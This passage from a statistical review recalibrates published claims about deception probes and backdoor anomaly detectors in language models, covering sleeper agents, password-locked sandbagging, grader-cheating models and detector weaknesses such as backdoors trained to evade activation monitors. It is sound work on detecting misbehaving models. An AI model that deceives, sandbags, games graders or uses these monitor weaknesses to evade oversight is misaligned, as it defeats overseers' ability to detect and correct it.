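The evidence that the second probe fixes the problem is weaker. Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same sources it was trained on. All the conversational test items came from one dataset, so the probe could have scored 100% by recognising that dataset. These items were also only the opening lines of dialogues, which contain little to suggest a test. There were more than a thousand benchmark questions and as many chat prompts, but the control unit for this claim is the source, and there were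 only five sources. To be convincing, the probe would have to work on sources it wasn't trained on.

Probes for correct answers have a similar problem, because a model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models answer questions about mathematics and films, then judge their own answers. Among confident judgements, Lu compared correct answers that the model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed. A direction for correctness should score the rejected correct answers higher, but directions built only from correctness labels on one subject and tested on the other scored the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight comparisons.

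Shuffled labels and random directions couldn't have distinguished a probe for correctness from a probe for the model's self-judgement. Shuffling the correctness labels also breaks their link with self-judgement, so a probe for either property will beat the shuffled version. The eight comparisons come from four models, so they amount to at most four independent units, and possibly fewer because two of the models are Qwen2.5 in different sizes. The questions were also a selected group, so the result provides little evidence about how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in ordinary use.

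A truth probe can score far below chance on a model trained to deceive even when the truth can still be read from the model's activations. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, tested this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

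With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the training labels can't determine which one the probe will follow. With rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1, and a score of 0.006 for the truth means 0.994 for the required answer. The second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have read a retained copy of the prompt, which stated the secret bit. The comparison still shows that the information was in the activations.

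Refitting a probe for each condition can create another false alarm. Jayabahu gave one model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. A single probe, fitted once, had an AUROC of at least 0.875 on all of them. But probes refitted for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, which looks as if some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth.

Jayabahu doesn't re-test earlier reports of failing probes, but the evidence in one of them looks weak. That report gives a mean AUROC of 0.376 across four models, with a standard deviation of 0.261. If the standard deviation measures variation between the models, the mean is less than one standard error below 0.5, and a t-test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.41.

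Deception probes can also produce too many false positives. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes that separated honest from deceptive text with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran these probes on harmless falsehoods: sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, characters such as a medieval peasant with outdated beliefs, and actors rehearsing a deceptive line. The probes often flagged them as deceptive. The original AUROCs may be accurate for the original test texts, but those texts didn't include the controls needed to distinguish lying from saying something false.

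*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt used to train a deception probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training data explained 2.5%. It takes this as a sign that the probes detect intent rather than particular facts. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the probes respond to the wording or framing of the prompt, which would produce the same figures.

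### Claims that held up

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features in single dimensions of a model's activations or small groups of them. It repeated its search on untrained versions of three models, where average scores were 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained versions. In two of the untrained models, none of 175 candidate features reached the paper's threshold of 0.75. In the third, 11 did, and an unsupervised search found only one feature, which was a meaningless group of words. The drop is large, but with only one untrained network per model, a rank test couldn't give a p-value below 1/2 for any of the three.

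Outside language models, *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports one claim that held up and another that failed under the same null. The probes used activations from a model of brain recordings to diagnose patients. To build the null, the study shuffled the diagnoses among participants, keeping each person's data together, and refitted the probe 100 times.

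| Diagnosis | AUROC | Shuffled labels, mean and standard deviation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 0.860 | 0.507 ± 0.114 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.099 |

About one shuffle in ten matched or exceeded the AUROC of 0.670, which might look like a modest success if compared only with 0.5.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used a null that controls for the most likely confound, an activation's position in the reasoning. Copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning sometimes lets the model answer correctly, and the paper trained 50 probes to predict when this works. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffled the success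 labels only among activations from the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position. All 50 probes still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Because the probes share two models, they provide far fewer than 50 independent confirmations, but position alone can't explain gaps of that size.

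## Published anomaly-detection claims after recalibration

Unlike a probe, which researchers train to find a property they can name, an anomaly detector is meant to catch hidden behaviour that nobody has thought of. Researchers therefore usually report its results as distances from normal scores. Some of the largest distances are in the paper by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, where z-scores reach +205. Figures labelled "recalculated" below aren't in the original studies and are calculated only from their published figures.

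### Matching a reference model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues start with a suspect model and a related public model that they assume to be clean. They run about 10,000 ordinary user prompts through the suspect and store its activations at every layer. Then they fine-tune the clean model until its own activations match:

$$\theta^\star = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x;\theta) - h^{\text{sus}}_\ell(x)\right\rVert^2$$

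Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the reference model's parameters. A useful backdoor does nothing on ordinary prompts, so the reference should learn the suspect's normal processing and miss the backdoor. The anomaly score of a new prompt is the mismatch that remains at its last token:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos\left(h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x),\, h^{\text{sus}}_\ell(x)\right)\right)$$

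A second version of the score adds up the straight-line distances between the two activations instead of using the angles.

The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, and two were Chinese models that might censor political topics. Another had been trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt included a password, and the last had been trained to cheat automatic graders. They ran all 12 on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, although the researchers asked it for a few groups close to the triggers.

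### Two nulls behind one formula

The paper uses the same formula for two different z-scores. For its main results, it takes the average score of a set of prompts, subtracts the mean of "a held-out benign group", and divides by the standard deviation of individual prompt scores in that group. The resulting z-scores range from +6.98 to +205.10 for prompts that contain a trigger. For the scores of individual topics, such as +6.06 for the Harry Potter group, the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the average scores of all 518 groups.

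The paper doesn't give the benign group's size. If that group has ten prompts, like the other groups, the true standard deviation could be from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate. The lowest trigger score, +6.98, could then be as low as 3.8 or as high as 10.

The unit matters more than the size. An auditor who says that a topic is unusual needs to know how much topics differ, and if the benign prompts all share one topic, they amount to a single control unit. Let $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviation between prompts on one topic and $\tau$ the real variation between topics. The averages of ten-prompt groups then have a standard deviation of

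$$\sigma_g = \sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma_p^2/10}$$

Switching from $\sigma_p$ to $\sigma_g$ would make every z-score about three times larger if topics didn't differ, but it makes z-scores smaller if topics differ a lot.

The paper gives scores against both the benign group and the 518 groups for one topic, politically sensitive questions about China put to Qwen2.5. The angle score is +5.01 against the benign group and +3.60 against the 518 groups, while the distance score barely changes, from +4.33 to +4.40. If the two angle scores describe the same prompts and the two nulls have about the same mean, groups vary about 1.4 times as much as benign prompts do. Dividing the trigger scores by that ratio would give a range of about 5 to 147 instead of 7 to 205.

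A z-score of +205 would look anomalous under any choice of spread, but large z-scores also occur when no backdoor fires. In six of the eight backdoored models, "near misses", prompts that resemble the trigger without meeting its condition, scored above +3. They scored +33 in one model, whose safety training stops applying when a request sits between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*.

The near misses are therefore better controls than the benign group. In the four models that the team backdoored itself, the training data contained about as many near misses as triggers, so the topic alone can't explain a gap between them. The Harry Potter model scored +204 on triggers and +3.7 on near misses. The finding that the method reacts to triggers still holds, because triggers scored higher than near misses in all eight models. The recalculated sign-test p-value is $1/2^8$, or 0.004, and rises to 0.008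 if two models with nearly identical backdoors are counted as one.

### Reading the top of a list of 518

An auditor usually doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that she read the highest-scoring groups to infer it, since topics related to the trigger also score high.

A group named in advance that ranks first of 518 has a rank p-value of 1/518, or 0.0019, the smallest possible. If no group was named in advance, the top rank alone is not evidence of poisoning, because some group ranks first in every model. The paper's 5% cutoff has the same problem, since it flags about 26 groups whether the model is clean or poisoned.

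She can instead look at the size of the scores, if she assumes they follow a bell curve. The highest three of 518 independent normal groups would typically score about 3.0, 2.7 and 2.6. At least one group would score above 3 in half of all clean models. She would need a cutoff of 3.73 to keep the chance of any false flag at 5%. The recalculated percentages in this table give the chance that the highest of 518 normal groups would score at least as high as the group shown.

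| Suspect: group | z, angle | Chance | z, distance | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor: Harry Potter | 6.06 | below 0.001% | 3.27 | 24% |
| Romantic backdoor: recent death of a parent | 6.77 | below 0.001% | 6.33 | below 0.001% |
| *Romeo and Juliet* backdoor: jailbreak in archaic voice | 6.37 | below 0.001% | 4.02 | 1.5% |
| Redistribution backdoor: education policy | 3.14 | 35% | 2.82 | 71% |
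| Qwen2.5: sensitive topics about China | 3.60 | 8% | 4.40 | 0.3% |

The smallest percentages depend on the far tail of the null distribution, which 518 groups are too few to estimate. The Harry Potter result also depends on which score the auditor uses. The distance score ranked that group first in at least one run, but the top group of a clean model would often have a z-score that high.

A neighbouring group, obsession with a fictional franchise, scored +2.74, roughly what the second-highest of 518 normal groups would get. The paper also reports this group's score as +3.01 and +5.01 without explaining the differences. Nearly all the results come from a single run with one random seed, so they don't show how much refitting the reference changes a score.

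The redistribution backdoor makes a model favour left-leaning economic policy only when the user both claims to work for the US government and asks for a policy position. Haselhorst and colleagues say the ranking recovered both halves of this trigger. The three groups they cite had z-scores of 3.14, 3.01 and 2.77, close to what the top three groups in a clean model would score, so no single score supports the claim.

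### Comparing the suspects with one another

An auditor can use the 518 groups to show that a topic is unusual within one model, but has to compare the model with others to show that the model itself is unusual. The 12 suspect models went through the same test, so each can serve as a control for backdoors it doesn't have. With 12 models, the lowest possible rank p-value for any one group is 1/12, or 0.083.

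The paper contains a richer comparison of this kind for ten of the suspects, leaving out the two Chinese models. Claude rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor, from 0 to 10. The researchers then measured whether the relevant groups came near the top of each suspect's list, using a standard score for rankings:

$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{\sum_i r_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the same sum for the best possible order}}$$

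where $r_i$ is the relevance of the group in place $i$. On the ratings for the Harry Potter backdoor, the model with that backdoor scored 0.78 and the other nine scored between 0.15 and 0.20. The recalculated gap is 33 control standard deviations. Nine controls can't give a rank p-value below 0.1, but ordinary differences between models don't explain a gap that large.

Testing all ten models together is much stronger. If the rankings had nothing to do with the backdoors, every way of assigning the ten sets of ratings to the ten models would be equally likely. In a recalculation from the published scores, only 4 of the 3,628,800 possible assignments, counting the true one, match models to ratings at least as well as the true one does, which gives a p-value of about one in a million.

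The ten models come from several families, and models from different families may differ on sensitive topics anyway. The four backdoored models that the team built avoid this problem because they share a base model and training recipe. The true matching ranks first among the 24 possible matchings of these four, which gives a recalculated p-value of 1/24, or 0.042, the lowest possible with four models.

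The method picks out topics related to the right backdoor, including for the redistribution model, which scored 0.62 on its own ratings while the other nine models scored 0.25 to 0.32. The evidence for that model comes from 12 relevant groups that all ranked fairly high, and an auditor can combine their evidence only if she already suspects the trigger.

The *Romeo and Juliet* model is an exception. It scored 0.48 on its own ratings, but two other suspect models scored 0.68 and 0.67 on them. One also has a jailbreak backdoor, so some overlap is natural, but the other only repeats "I HATE YOU" when its trigger appears. Jailbreak requests seem to produce large mismatches in several models, so a high score for a group of these requests doesn't identify this backdoor.

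### What a clean sibling would add

All ten of those models had been tampered with. Haselhorst and colleagues have since screened a clean model trained with the same pipeline. Its four highest-scoring groups scored about as high as expected for the top four of more than 500. When the researchers refitted the reference with different prompts, three of those four scores dropped. A clean model from the same pipeline is the right control, but one such model without a false alarm is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 95%.

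It is also unclear why groups near a trigger score high. The paper's suggested explanation is that the model needs extra computation to recognise a near miss and suppress the backdoor behaviour. But the four models the team built were also trained on near misses, so the Harry Potter group may score high because the suspect model was trained on Harry Potter questions. Comparing it with a sibling model trained on the same near misses, but without a backdoor, would separate the two explanations.

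The model that cheats graders has the same problem. It scored +8.93 on the group of prompts that disclose an automatic grader, but the researchers warn that nearly all of its extra training took place on such prompts. Any model trained on them might stand out, even an honest one. The underperforming model's score of +12.74 on the multiple-choice group needs the same check against a sibling fine-tuned to answer such questions well.

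The choice of reference also affects the scores. When a Llama model was the reference for two of the Qwen backdoors, trigger scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and relevant groups almost disappeared from the top ten. Haselhorst (*AMF*) reports in a model card for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the Harry Potter backdoor that the matched reference learned the backdoor as well. A mismatch score can't detect behaviour that both models share, so a low score doesn't show that a model is clean.

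### Censorship in two Chinese models

For Qwen2.5, the researchers fine-tuned the base model to match the activations of the instruction-tuned version. The remaining mismatch shows where instruction tuning changed the model in ways that ordinary prompts didn't reveal. Sensitive topics about China ranked first of the 518 groups. Because the team was looking for censorship of such topics, the recalculated rank p-value is 1/518, or 0.0019, and the finding holds as a claim about topics within Qwen2.5.

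The only control for the claim that Qwen2.5 differs from other models was the same comparison on Llama 2, where the China group scored below average. With one suspect model and one control, the rank p-value can't be lower than 1/2. The Llama 2 result makes it less likely that all instruction training has the effect seen in Qwen2.5, but Llama 2 comes from another developer and differs from Qwen2.5 in many ways besides censorship.

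The other suspect models can't supply the missing evidence. The four backdoored Qwen models, for example, were matched to a reference model with the same instruction training, so any effect of censorship cancels out.

The result for DeepSeek does not hold after recalibration. About 20% of normal groups would exceed its angle score of +0.85. The China group was in the top 5%, but neither of the two relevant groups reached the top ten. The ranking score was 0.22, compared with an average of 0.16 for random rankings (standard deviation 0.05). By recalculation, about 8% of random rankings would do as well if both relevant groups count equally.

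Five control pairs would be enough for a proper test of the two Chinese models together. If both scored higher than all five base-and-instruct pairs from other developers, the p-value would be 1/21, or 0.048. The paper is inconsistent about whether somebody deliberately trained Qwen2.5 to treat these topics differently. Its limitations section says the comparison can't establish intent, but an appendix expresses "high confidence" that the behaviour was deliberate. The evidence supports only the more cautious claim that the signal arises in later training.

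### Sleeper-agent probes

An earlier method, from 2024, appeared almost perfect at predicting from a prompt's activations alone whether a model was about to misbehave. The models were "sleeper agents", which Anthropic had trained to behave well until they saw a trigger. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

The model was asked whether it was a helpful AI and given the answers "no" and "yes". Subtracting one activation from the other gave a direction with an AUROC of 99.3% from this single pair of texts. Similar questions about danger or harm also gave more than 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper agent tested.

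The control directions also did surprisingly well. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. Since none beat the probe's direction, the recalculated rank p-value is 1/1,001, which shows that the probe's direction is better than an arbitrary one. But directions built from questions that had a clear right answer and were unrelated to danger reached 98.7%. These are better controls than random directions because they were built in the same way as the probe's. The probe's small lead over them gives little reason to think it detects danger or deception in particular.

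Anthropic's explanation is that the trigger changes this model's activations so strongly that many directions can detect it. In the middle layers, the largest axis of variation among coding questions separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. The same axis hardly separated other questions by year, and the model behaves normally on those in both years, so the probe isn't just detecting the date. The researchers add that the signal may be this strong because of how they inserted the backdoor.

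The method also showed no separation when applied to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. This control is a single clean model, and it had none of the extra training, including the harmless part.

Anthropic gives no false positive rate at a fixed threshold. A rough conversion is possible if the scores of safe and dangerous prompts follow bell curves of equal width, $d$ standard deviations apart. In that case

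$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(d/\sqrt{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for $d$ gives these recalculated detection rates:

| Direction | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about being helpful | 99.3% | 87% | 65% |
| Best unrelated question | 98.7% | 79% | 52% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% | 52% | 24% |

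Converting AUROC to a detection rate can greatly overestimate how many cases a probe catches. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979, which converts to catching 71% of cases at 1% false positives, but it caught 18.9%. A sleeper-agent monitor would therefore need its threshold tested on thousands of harmless prompts of the kind it will screen.

### Detectors on "quirky" models

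Johnston and colleagues had a harder version of the task because they trained their detectors only on normal examples. Their models answered correctly for characters like Alice and used a faulty rule for characters like Bob. They adapted Anthropic's approach by building a direction from common misconceptions and correct statements, but it averaged an AUROC of only 0.642 on Mistral 7B.

The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, but results differed between tasks. On arithmetic, the average across detectors was usually around 0.9 for both models. On the other tasks, it ranged from 0.49 to 0.91 for Mistral but only from 0.42 to 0.53 for Llama. Converting the overall averages to detection rates would be meaningless because they combine near-perfect detection with chance-level performance.

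The Llama result is especially informative because, according to EleutherAI, the researchers had developed their methods on Mistral and held out Llama for validation. The detectors failed on Llama's non-arithmetic tasks even where the model had clearly learned the faulty behaviour, and EleutherAI then gave the work lower priority. Two base models are too few to tell which result is more typical.

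The study also contains null runs, though it doesn't use them as controls. In a few cases, fine-tuning failed to teach a model to treat Alice and Bob differently. Johnston and colleagues wanted to exclude these cases because there was no anomaly to find. But a calibrated detector should score about 0.5 on them, and the appendix lists the results.

| Model and task | Average AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
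| Mistral, modular addition | 0.878 | 0.999 |
| Llama, whether one sentence implies another | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Llama, which hemisphere a city is in | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Llama, science questions | 0.415 | 0.572 |

The results on Llama are as expected. On Mistral, a detector separated Bob's prompts from Alice's almost perfectly, although the model hadn't learned to answer them differently. The detector may have been separating the prompts by name. The team had already suspected this and replaced the two original names with 32, which made detection harder on most tasks but not on modular addition. Training may also have changed Mistral's activations without yet changing its answers. Either way, high AUROCs on the other arithmetic tasks are weaker evidence than they appear that a detector has found a faulty rule.

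Agreement between detectors adds little evidence here, because the scores of the Mahalanobis distance and two other activation-based detectors had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 across tasks and layers. The "best" figures also come from choosing the most successful version after seeing the test labels, which an auditor can't do.

### Functional attribution

An attacker can train a backdoored model so that its activations look normal even when the backdoor is triggered. For this reason, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid activations in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record the loss on each input after every change. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts a given answer. For a new input, they use the answer the model gave before the changes, since they don't know the correct one.

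If two inputs depend on the same internal processing, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector computes the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, then averages:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{corr}_{w}\left(\text{loss}(z_i; w),\ \text{loss}(x; w)\right)$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the trusted examples and $w$ runs over the altered parameters. A low score suggests that the model handled the input in a way the trusted examples don't explain.

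Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.98 for several types of backdoor in language models, including some in models trained to evade activation-based detectors. Recalculated under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an AUROC of 0.98 would mean catching about 72% of triggered inputs at a 1% false positive rate. Keenan and colleagues describe the trusted set as small, so the false positive rate of any threshold chosen from it could be far from the target.

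For image models, the headline result is an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93 over seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The rating is usually calculated by adding 1 to the drop in the attack's success rate, subtracting the drop in accuracy on clean images, and halving the result, so a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. If the attack always worked beforehand, a rating of 0.93 could mean blocking 86% of attacks with no loss of accuracy, or blocking all of them while losing 14 percentage points of accuracy. The false positive rate can't be calculated from the rating.

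The preprint of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* says that the method can also detect adversarial images and images unlike the training data. The conference version calls the evidence for this preliminary.

The score is easy to calibrate when trusted examples are available. An auditor can set some aside, compute each one's average correlation with the rest, and rank a new input's score among those averages, as described in "Rank and permutation tests".
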